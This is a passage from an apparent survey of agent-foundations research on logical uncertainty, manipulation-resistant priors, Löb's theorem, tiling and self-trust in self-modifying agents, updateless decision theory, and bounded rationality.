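Demski's remedy was to judge every policy by the fixed prior the agent has before it proves anything. In ordinary situations, where nobody is predicting the agent, the policy that looked best in advance should still look best after a proof arrives. When the agent plans for a proof of A turning up, it uses its probabilities conditional on that event. If its later self used different probabilities, the earlier self would expect it to choose worse and would want to rewrite it. This seems to require Bayesian updating on proofs. Demski therefore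 built a reasoner that updates on "PA has a proof of t". The main theorem of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a manipulator can halve this reasoner's odds too, for a wide class of sentences.

It seemed that an agent must either update on proofs in some non-Bayesian way and want to change itself, or update by Bayes' theorem and be open to manipulation. Demski called this "concerning but not yet totally damning".

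Within weeks Demski found a weak point in the argument. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) distinguishes two ways a reasoner can endorse its future self. It can require the future self's beliefs to match its present conditional probabilities, or it can defer to the future self, assigning A a probability of p given that the future self will assign A a probability of p. Deference is enough to make the reasoner approve of its future self's plans. Deference would also require Bayesian updating if the reasoner knew exactly how its future self would respond to each proof, but it usually doesn't, because the response may involve calculations it hasn't done.

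Reflective stability therefore requires only something weaker than Bayesian updating on proofs. Demski had mistaken this weaker requirement for Bayesian updating. This removes the argument that an agent must choose between the two faults, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a Bayesian reasoner for other reasons, such as the simplicity of having one prior and one update rule.

### Eisenstat's prior

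Someone at MIRI made a different suggestion in discussion with Demski. Suppose a person shows you balls from a ball pit, and they are all red. The pit is probably mostly red if the person picks at random, but you have learned much less if the person is looking for red balls. The manipulated reasoner ignores this difference because it updates only on the theorem, not on the fact that somebody chose to present it. In 2016, Demski did not see how to model that choice.

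Sam Eisenstat found a way, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It works as follows:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights. If it contradicts the sentences drawn so far by Boolean logic alone, throw it away and draw again. Repeat this forever to get an infinite sequence.
3. Let the probability of x be the chance that x appears anywhere in the sequence. For every x, either x or "not x" is certain to appear eventually.
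4. Treat the sequence as the list of announcements that some source, such as a theorem prover, will make. When the source announces t in nth place, update on "the nth sentence is t".

Demski had already used the random drawing. Eisenstat's new idea is the last step, where the older method would have updated on "t appears somewhere in the sequence". A program can approximate the new prior's probabilities to any desired accuracy, both before and after an update.

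Suppose x and "not x" each have a weight of 0.01, and the announcements so far have settled neither. The next draw then has at least a 1% chance of being x and at least a 1% chance of being "not x", no matter how the manipulator chose those announcements. The probability of x therefore always lies between 1% and 99%. In general, it is at least the weight of x and at most 1 minus the weight of "not x".

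In the halving trick, the source announces "x implies t". This makes x less likely, because "not t" may now come up before x does, which would settle x as false. A manipulator can add thousands of these rivals to x, but their total weight is below 1, so they can't push x's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

The probabilities also converge. If the announcements eventually settle x, its probability goes to 0 or 1 and stays there. If they never do, we can take a finite collection of sentences that includes x and whose weights total 0.9999. The sentences outside it have a total weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of the weight of x. So at least 99% of the time, the draws will settle x before they produce any sentence outside the collection.

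There are only finitely many ways to mark the sentences in the collection true or false, so after some point announcements stop ruling any out. Any later announcement can affect x only through sentences outside the collection. These matter at most 1% of the time, so no later announcement can move the probability of x by more than one percentage point. Larger collections make this bound as small as we like, so the probability has a limit.

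The same argument shows that the limit depends only on which sentences the source eventually announces, not on their order. If they include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA. Eisenstat's reasoner is computable and Bayesian, and it converges whatever order the proofs arrive in.

### What the prior cannot learn

The prior achieves this by assuming that the source chooses what to show at random, with fixed probabilities. No real theorem prover works this way, but the reasoner keeps the assumption whatever it is shown. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) calls the escape "a bit cheaty" for this reason. If someone shows the reasoner one blue block after another and hides the red ones, it never comes to expect the next block to be blue.

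Suppose the source announces that the first entry in some table is even, then that the second is even, and so on up to the thousandth. These claims have no Boolean connection to the claim that entry 1,001 is even, so the reasoner has no grounds for becoming more confident in that claim, though a person would have guessed the rule long before the thousandth entry. The prior also has the problem described in the previous section: because its limiting beliefs are coherent and computably approximable, it must give some true universal laws a probability close to zero.

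The fixed bounds give most sentences little protection. Another commenter on the illustrated version points out that, because the weights add up to 1, only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. For example, at most a hundred can have a weight of 1% or more. All the rest have a floor below 1%, and a manipulator may be able to swing their probabilities almost from one extreme to the other before they converge. Convergence guarantees that the swings eventually die down, but gives no useful limit on how long they last.

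Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, tried to let the prior learn rules. The new construction draws random programs as well as random sentences. Each program reads the list of sentences so far and accepts or rejects a proposed next sentence within a time limit. A program drops out if it would have rejected the actual history, and the weights of the surviving programs determine whether x or "not x" is more likely to be added. Announcements that fit a rule therefore make the reasoner more confident that the rule will continue to hold.

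Appel's rules only check sentences; they don't generate them. If the reasoner trusted a program that generates an endless list of truths, nobody could calculate how long it would take for x or "not x" to appear, so nobody could approximate the probability of x in a known time. Appel soon reported a gap even with rules that only check. One such rule says that a list may not contain x together with some sentences and the claim that those sentences jointly imply "not x". This rule is sound, but a list can reach a point where it forbids both x and "not x". However well the rule has worked so far, the prior comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the list reaching such a point and the rule then lapsing.

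### An honest speaker

Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) suggests that these difficulties go deeper than the details of one construction. Filtered evidence is a set of true reports that somebody has selected. Bayesians usually recommend dealing with it as Eisenstat does, by updating on the fact that the speaker said X and not on X alone. Demski considers a Bayesian listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and argues that the listener cannot meet four conditions together:

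- Rich hypothesis space: the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker's producing any given list of claims that a program can generate. (One has to leave out lists that contradict themselves, since an honest speaker could not produce them.)
- Belief in honesty: given that the speaker claims X at some time, the listener gives X probability 1. The speaker may leave things out but doesn't lie.
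- Minimal consistency: the probabilities of X and "not X" add up to no more than 1.
- Computability: a program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker will list exactly the theorems of PA, in the order a certain program finds them. H has positive probability by the first condition. Suppose H is true. Every claim then fits H and rules out the hypotheses that predicted a different claim, so after finitely many claims the probability of H rises above one half.

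For any theorem T that the speaker has not yet reached, H implies that the speaker will claim T at some definite time, so the listener gives that event a probability above one half. Since the listener believes the speaker is honest, it must also give T a probability above one half. This holds for every theorem, so by minimal consistency every refutable sentence has a probability below one half. A program that could calculate the listener's probabilities would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

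Demski calls the result a theorem or conjecture because the post argues informally and leaves the formal details open. The least obvious step in the sketch is that H rises above one half. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, because the chance that the speaker will produce the whole list, divided by the chance of its first n claims, tends to 1 as n grows. The main remaining task is to state precisely how the listener's beliefs about claims relate to its beliefs about facts.

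All four conditions contribute to the conflict. Eisenstat's prior meets the last three but avoids the conflict because its hypothesis space is not rich. It gives probability 1 to the announcements eventually settling every sentence, so it gives probability zero to a speaker who announces only theorems of PA. A listener who treats the claims as meaningless noises can learn to predict them without believing any of them. A listener who gives every claim about the world probability 1 trusts the speaker and is computable, but its beliefs contradict each other. An uncomputable listener can meet the other three conditions by assigning probabilities to all consistent lists of claims and believing, under each list, everything on it.

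### Objections to the argument

In the comments, one reader asked why a listener confident in H can't be wrong about what the theorems are. The listener might give a 1% chance to the speaker claiming T and a 99% chance to the speaker claiming "not T". Demski answered that H is a hypothesis about which words the speaker says and when. If H has a probability above one half and includes the speaker claiming T at a certain time, that claim must also have a probability above one half. A Bayesian can't accept a hypothesis now and its consequences only later, after working them out.

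The reader then objected that the problem comes mainly from assuming the listener can reason at once about everything a program will ever produce, and has little to do with honesty. On this view, nobody can perfectly model a speaker as complicated as they are, so it is no surprise that nobody can update perfectly on what such a speaker says.

The reader is right about where the uncomputability comes from, but it affects what the listener believes about arithmetic only because the listener believes the speaker is honest. The listener can predict each claim in turn by running H's program a little further, so it can have an exact model of the speaker among its hypotheses and still be computable, as Demski replied. No program can answer in general whether the speaker will ever claim T, and a listener that only predicts words never has to. Believing that the speaker is honest forces the listener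 to answer, because the probability of T must then be at least as high as the probability that the speaker will claim it at some time.

Demski accepted part of the criticism, and agreed that the argument would be better presented as a negative result about whether Eisenstat's prior could be modified to learn more. The post also lacked a practical case in which Bayesian reasoning fails. A reply from 2023, *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, offers one. Two political camps each have many news sources of unknown reliability, and anyone persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. Judging which sources are reliable requires knowing which camp is right, and vice versa. This difficulty is real, but it differs from the one facing Demski's listener, who would fail even with unlimited time. With finitely many sources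 and possible levels of reliability, a program can work out the Bayesian answer, though it may take far too long.

### Where the conflict went

Eisenstat's prior is the clearest success so far for redescribing the problem. The manipulation theorem assumes that a reasoner who sees a proof of t learns only t, but the reasoner also knows that t was the sentence it saw next. There is good reason to include this knowledge even apart from avoiding the theorem, since anyone drawing conclusions from balls picked from a pit should consider how they were picked.

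But this reason supports only one of Eisenstat's two changes, counting the announcement as evidence. The other change treats the announcements as draws from a lottery whose weights never change, which keeps the probabilities within their bounds. If the reasoner may also consider that the source is following a rule, it can learn from patterns, but Demski's argument then applies, and the reasoner has to give up its trust in the source, its minimal consistency or its computability. After the redescription, Bayesian updating no longer conflicts with convergence on any order of proofs, but learning from the source conflicts with believing what it announces.

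Logical induction avoids both conflicts by dropping the requirement to be Bayesian. The price of T need not reflect an implication of a successful hypothesis until some trader has worked it out. Eisenstat's prior is still progress for someone who wants to keep Bayes' theorem, because in 2016 nobody knew whether any computable Bayesian, even one that learned nothing from patterns, could converge whatever order the proofs arrived in.

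## Trusting one's own future reasoning

Demski's listener had to infer "X is true" from "the speaker will claim X". An agent that can rewrite its own program needs to make a similar inference about itself, from "my future self will conclude X" to "X is true". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, severely limits when logic allows this inference.

AIXI avoids the problem by assuming that its later versions will maximize expected utility, as Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. A real agent has no guarantee of this. Its future self is, in Demski and Garrabrant's description, just another part of the environment, so the agent has to judge a new version of its code as it would judge any other machine it might build.

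*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties does not want to remove them from its later selves, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) also calls the tiling problem "reflective consistency". A single property rarely tiles by itself. An agent that cares about honesty but reasons badly might talk itself into building a successor that lies, so a tiling argument usually has to cover the agent's whole design.

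An agent that could check its successor by predicting everything it will do would gain little from having a cleverer successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who set out the tiling problem in 2013, therefore argued that trust should rest on general facts about how the successor decides. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Someone who lets a stronger chess player take over their game has this kind of trust, because they can't predict the next move but have good reason to expect it to be better than their own.

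### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Write □A for the sentence "T proves A". Martin Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

T can prove □A → A ("if A has a proof in T, then A is true") only for sentences A that it already proves. This is surprising because people who accept T also believe that all its theorems are true, so one might expect T to prove □A → A for every A.

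The proof uses three facts about □. If T proves A, then T also proves □A. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. And T proves □A → □□A.

1. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A.
2. T proves L → (□L → A). By the first two facts, T also proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. By the third fact, □L implies □□L, so T proves □L → □A.
4. Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves □L → A. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
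5. By the first fact, T proves □L. Together with □L → A, this gives A.

If A is the sentence "0 = 1", then □A → A amounts to "T is consistent". Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The derivation also works when □ means something other than proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies it to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which assume the same three facts. Logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the language contains self-referring sentences like L, it follows that the agent knows everything, including contradictions. Logics of belief add only the assumption that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. But this is □A → A where A is a contradiction, which is enough for the derivation to show that the agent believes everything, including contradictions.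 The paper proposes two weaker logics in which the derivation fails.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a clever but untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes actions. The agent has a fallback action for every observation, such as doing nothing, and takes a suggested action only if the suggester proves in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

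Suppose the suggester now proposes a rewrite that would give the next version a better suggester but have it check proofs in T exactly as before. To approve the rewrite, the agent needs a proof in T that the new version will do at least as well as the new version's fallback. By reading the new code, it can prove that each of the new version's actions will either be the fallback or come with a T-proof that it is at least as good. It must then get from "T proves that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good". That step is □A → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only where T already proves A. The agent doesn't have those proofs, because it doesn't know which actions the new version will take. It therefore turns down a rewrite that its designers can see is safe, a failure called the Löbian obstacle.

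Adding □A → A to T as an axiom for every A makes T prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, and also that 0 = 1.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that this would be an improvement. It has the same problem and a second one. Before making a rewrite, it has to prove that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. But it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, and if it is, the unchanged machine might find a "proof" in favor of any action, including the best one. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

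### The button that nobody presses

Too much self-trust causes the opposite failure. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice tomorrow, running the same code. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies every day, so the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky described this failure in 2013 as the procrastination paradox.

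An agent can carry out this reasoning formally if it accepts □A → A for its own proofs, but not if it uses ZFC. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent presses the button by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. To prove this, it would have to infer "the button will get pressed" from "tomorrow's agent has a proof that the button will get pressed". ZFC doesn't allow that inference, so the agent presses the button.

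Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A solution that just restored the step the obstacle blocks would bring the paradox back. Changing the formal system may not help either, because the informal argument only needs a logic that allows enough trust in one's successor.

### Repairs for agents that act on proofs

The simplest repair uses a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can't justify another in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many, and each successor can prove less than its predecessor.

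Reversing the stack, so that each Tₙ has axioms saying that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, gives an endless supply of theories but makes T₀ inconsistent. Adding one to every index turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can show this. So T₀ proves that its own theorems are theorems of T₁ and therefore true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this argument by making the axioms in Tₙ about Tₙ₊₁ apply only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as set theory. The resulting theories are consistent, but T₀ proves that the stronger theory is inconsistent, which is an odd thing for an agent to believe.

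Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each Tₙ proves that any Π1 sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. An example of a Π1 sentence is "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". An agent that starts with T₀ can use this sequence of theories to justify rewriting itself any number of times, as long as it can state its goal as a Π1 sentence.

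A goal of maximizing total utility qualifies if the agent discounts the future enough that the utility still to come after time t shrinks toward zero as t grows. An action is then at least as good as the fallback exactly when, for all times s and t, the action's utility up to time s plus the most it could add afterwards is at least the fallback's utility up to time t. If the utilities and discount factors are computable, a program can check this inequality for any given s and t. The goal that somebody eventually presses the button, which produces the procrastination paradox, doesn't qualify because no finite stretch of time can refute it.

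*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) restricts the successor instead of the goal. The successor may think but not act, so the first agent only has to accept the successor's judgement that a particular action is permissible. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring changes to part of its code, which would prevent it from redesigning itself completely.

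*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) is a more recent attempt that changes what the agent has to prove. It considers a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designers want it to be good, meaning that every program in every chain of successors starting with it takes the chocolate. A natural design takes the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y only if T proves that Y is good. This program can accept a copy of itself only if T proves □(Y is good) → Y is good for every Y. When Y is a program that refuses chocolate, this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T, so T can't prove it.

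In Payor's alternative, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. The new program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good in this sense. For the program to be good, T must prove Y good whenever T proves Y good. This is trivially true, so the program accepts its own copy. A reader objected that the circular definition might have many solutions, so that agents using different ones would distrust each other. The reader withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

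The program concludes only that a proof of each successor's goodness will exist when it is needed. People who believe T's theorems can then infer that its distant descendants will take the chocolate, but the program never reaches that conclusion itself. Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a comment from thirteen years earlier. The new program still rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because approving it would require T to prove □□A → □A.

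The method also works only for goals that every successor must meet immediately. Suppose we call an agent good if it presses the button now or has a provably good successor. An agent that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then good exactly when T proves it good. By Löb's theorem, T does prove this, so the agent counts as good even though it never presses the button, which is the procrastination paradox again.

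### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a coherent probability assignment P can cover sentences about P itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can pick out the true sentences.

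P obeys a reflection principle: if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. The sentence D, defined as "P(D) is less than 0.5", shows how P avoids paradox. If P(D) were less than 0.5, P would give probability 1 to that statement, which is D itself, so P(D) would be 1. If P(D) were greater than 0.5, P would give probability 1 to the statement that it is, so P(D) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(D) is exactly 0.5. P therefore gives probability 1 to the statement that P(D) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability 0.5 to the statement that P(D) is below 0.5.

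This self-knowledge has serious limits. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that P exists but not how to compute it, as Yudkowsky notes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. The principle also describes P from the outside. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P cannot give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated in its own language. This complicates tiling, because an agent has to know that its successor will reason well, not just have a successor that does.

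Probabilities do not remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that it affects this system in almost the same form. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes the same problem in agents that use reflective oracles, hypothetical devices derived from the same logic. It relays Fallenstein's suggestion to allow only utility functions on which sufficiently late actions make little difference. The agent then has a reason to press the button soon, but it must also regard a civilization that ends after a long enough time as almost as good as one that never ends.

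Logical inductors, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, have a form of self-trust that a program can achieve. They learn not to expect their probabilities to move in any particular direction, but that alone would be a weak kind of trust. Someone might give A a probability of 50% and expect to end up certain that A is false if it is true, and certain that A is true if it is false. Their expected future probability is still 50%, even though they expect to get the answer exactly wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger. Roughly,

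P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≥ p.

If the inductor learns that it will later assign A a probability above 95%, it assigns A at least about 95% now, even if A seemed unlikely before.

The exact inequality would sometimes be a mistake. Let A be the statement "my later self will give A a probability below 50%". Anyone who learns that the later self will give A at least 50% should conclude that A is false. The theorem allows for this by giving the present self only a slightly blurred reading of the later probability. If the inductor learns that the later probability is exactly 50%, it gives A a probability near 0, but if it learns only that the later probability is extremely close to 50%, it gives A roughly 50%.

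This requirement is weaker than □A → A because it concerns high probability instead of truth and holds only in the limit. The second weakness matters more for an agent about to make one irreversible change. The inductor's prices on any single day can be absurd, so the theorem does not guarantee that a decision based on them is sound. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their inductor is not a decision-making algorithm. An agent using it might trust its future beliefs about which action is best and still not want its future self to choose the way it will.

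### Paying when the coin lands heads

An agent can trust its future beliefs completely and still want to change its future decisions. Slepnev's puzzle about the millionth digit of pi is a variant of counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. Demski and colleagues use a version with a fair coin instead of the digit. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

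Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 in expectation (half of $100 minus half of $10), but once the coin has landed heads, the two most popular decision theories both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent that follows either theory and knows about the game in advance would pay up to $45 for a device that forced it to hand over the $10.

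Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves by never updating the probabilities it uses to choose actions. A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. In the first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that observes o picks the action a with the highest expected utility given that its policy responds to o with a. The agent calculates expected utility from its fixed prior, so it pays the $10.

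UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red in the other round, the expected value is 10(1 − q) dollars for green and 5q dollars for red. It therefore presses red when q is above two thirds, and it may reason this way in both rounds and get $5 instead of $10. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once, so it presses green both times.

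### The tiling theorems of 2025

UDT seems like it should tile, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof before their own. In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a fixed way to certain other observations. Each such action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to use the iron.

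All the theorems assume some form of fairness, because without it an environment could penalize agents for not modifying themselves. A fair environment may penalize an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Under Policy Fairness, two policies with the same outward behavior have the same expected utility.

With this assumption, the theorem for UDT 1.1 has a one-line proof. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, there is another with the same expected utility in which it only pretends to and then behaves the same way, so the agent never strictly prefers self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent computes its whole policy in advance, so no decision depends on trusting a later one and the Vingean principle doesn't apply.

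Their second theorem concerns UDT 1.0 and adds Policy Coordination, which says that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged individually, also looks at least as good as the agent's own. This rules out cases like the red and green buttons. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself at some point. By fairness, the policy that pretends to do so is just as good overall, so by coordination its action at that point looks just as good too, which contradicts the preference. The agent's trust follows directly from the assumption that its choices are already well coordinated, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

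The third theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. Imagine a robot that could rewire itself in the morning so that it is sure to recharge in the evening. The proof compares this with the robot's ordinary morning actions, using five assumptions:

1. Limited Self-Modification: the rewiring fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
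2. Fine-Grained Fairness: rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will recharge in the evening anyway. Its value is therefore no higher than that of the best pair of actions, an ordinary one for the morning and any one for the evening.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the robot knows only that in the evening it will take whichever action belongs to the best pair. With its best ordinary morning action, it must then expect at least the value of the best pair, as if it knew which evening action that was. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)
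4. Action Coordination: the robot is certain that the evening action in the best pair is the one it would pick by considering the evening separately.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the robot is certain that it will choose its evening action by the UDT 1.0 rule.

The last two assumptions imply that the robot learns nothing new from "I will take the evening action that belongs to the best pair." The best pair is therefore worth no more than the robot's best ordinary morning action, and rewiring is no better than that action. The result is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the robot knows the rule it will use to choose but needn't know which action it will choose.

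Demski and colleagues doubt the third assumption most. It requires the agent to know the exact value of its future choice, or to overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. For example, suppose an agent will choose this evening between two options with expected values of 60 and 40, but it hasn't finished comparing them and thinks it is equally likely to choose either. It may expect only 50 from "whichever I choose", while the assumption requires it to expect at least 60. Such an agent could have a good reason to commit to an option now.

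They also acknowledge that the limits on self-modification are severe and that the proof needs probabilities about the agent's own expected utilities. Christiano's system could supply those probabilities without contradiction, but no program can compute it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, lets the third assumption fail by some amount ε. It shows that this error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent can gain at most ε by modifying itself. It also proves that if an agent faces the problem repeatedly and learns from the results, its average gain from self-modification tends to zero. The result allows large errors to continue forever, provided they become rare enough.

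The improvement needs new assumptions. Suppose one morning action beats another by 0.1 whatever the robot does in the evening. It scores 0.9 against 0.8 with one evening action, and 0.2 against 0.1 with the other. If the robot expects to follow the better morning action with the worse evening action, and the worse morning action with the better evening one, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the worse morning action. The follow-up's main theorem therefore assumes that the choices in the two situations are statistically independent. This assumption is uncomfortable because the agent makes both choices by the same rule.

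Another version drops independence but requires average payoffs to stay constant and the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often. No agent can do that if one of the actions might destroy it.

### Whether rationality requires stability

Demski and colleagues propose tiling as a condition of rationality. They argue that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. Their example is causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Omega puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a thousand dollars beside it. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is in the box. But an agent that follows the theory and hears about the game before Omega makes its prediction will want to become one that takes only the closed box.

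However, an agent can have good reasons to change its decision method that don't reveal a flaw in that method. If an eccentric billionaire pays a fortune to anyone who will choose by alphabetical order from now on, a rational agent may well accept. Fairness assumptions exclude this case, so the most one can require is stability in fair environments, and people can disagree about which environments are fair. Policy Fairness lets payoffs depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise, so Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both count as fair. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that a fair test rewards only the effects of actions the agent actually takes. On that stricter definition, neither puzzle shows that ordinary updating is at fault. Most of the dispute about paying the $10 is therefore a dispute about which definition of fairness to use.

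Stability is also weak evidence of rationality because it is easy to achieve. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it satisfies the conclusion of every theorem above. A UDT agent with a foolish prior may be stable too, since it judges each proposed correction by that same prior.

Demski and colleagues take bad priors seriously because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. To illustrate what a better theory should do, they use a counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what you would do after seeing those tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them as evidence and pays when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and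 pays regardless. They would like an agent with limited computing power to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, updating on them unless it has a good reason not to. They do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

The case for stability is stronger when it rests on safety rather than rationality. If a capable agent wants to replace its decision rule and can, a proof about its behavior under the old rule is a poor guide to what it will do later. Anyone who relies on such a proof for safety needs the relevant properties to last, whether or not discarding them would be irrational. This reason applies only to properties worth keeping, since an agent that satisfies a tiling theorem would preserve a harmful goal just as well.

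## Weakening a requirement to fit limited reasoners

Many of the repairs described so far weaken a requirement. A logical inductor becomes coherent only in the limit, and the follow-up to the tiling theorems lets an agent's trust in its later choices be off by a small amount ε. Weakening seems the mildest response to an impossibility theorem because it doesn't abandon any requirement outright, but how much of the requirement survives depends on what the weaker version guarantees at the time someone has to act.

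### Three ways to ask for less

One way to weaken a requirement is to apply it only in the limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several grades of computability, two of which show how much weaker this makes the requirement. A quantity is estimable if a program can compute it to any accuracy we specify beforehand, as with pi. It is limit-computable, or computably approximable, if a program's guesses converge to it, but with no known bound on the current guess's error. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by answering "no", running the other program, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The guess is eventually right, but a "no" after a million steps may still be wrong. A requirement that applies only in the limit therefore guarantees nothing at any finite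 time, and a reasoner can behave absurdly for a thousand years and still meet it.

Allowing a small error can give a guarantee that holds now, not only in the limit, but this isn't always possible. A program that stayed within 0.49 of some coherent probability assignment on every sentence of arithmetic would put all the theorems above one half and all the refutable sentences below it, which no program can do. The same argument rules out any error bound below one half. A bound of exactly one half is achievable but useless, because a program can meet it by assigning one half to every sentence. The lack of a useful bound helps explain why work on logical priors turned to guarantees in the limit instead.

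When a small error is possible, it matters what we average it over. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, distinguishes a strategy that is nearly optimal when judged before play starts from one that stays nearly optimal in every situation the player thinks possible. Suppose a strategy loses $10 in a situation to which the player gives one chance in a thousand. Before play starts, the expected loss is one cent, so the strategy can still count as nearly optimal. If the situation arises, the player loses the full $10.

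We can also keep a requirement strict but apply it only against opponents with limited computing power. Cryptographers do this when they settle for a cipher that nobody can break with a feasible amount of computing. The logical induction criterion does it too, since it only rules out exploitation by traders that run reasonably fast. At a finite time, such a requirement protects the reasoner only if its actual opponents are as limited as the theorist assumed. For example, a bookie who knows the 87,653rd digit of pi can still take money from a logical inductor that hasn't worked it out.

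A theory of limited rationality also has to specify which limits count. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a dispute about this between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr objects that such theories excuse people for slow thinking and short memories but not for bias or delusion, and that only convention separates the two groups. Thorstad answers that the limits that count are fixed features of an agent's mental architecture, such as the capacity of its working memory, and not its current contents. Lopez-Wild prefers to hold everyone to one standard, namely what a computer program could do in principle. This avoids arguments about individual cases, but it is very generous about the reasoner's abilities because it ignores limits on time and memory.

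### Matching pennies

Several impossibility theorems had made it look hopeless to learn about agents who are as capable as you are and who are learning about you. Weakening a requirement has led to a full solution of this problem.

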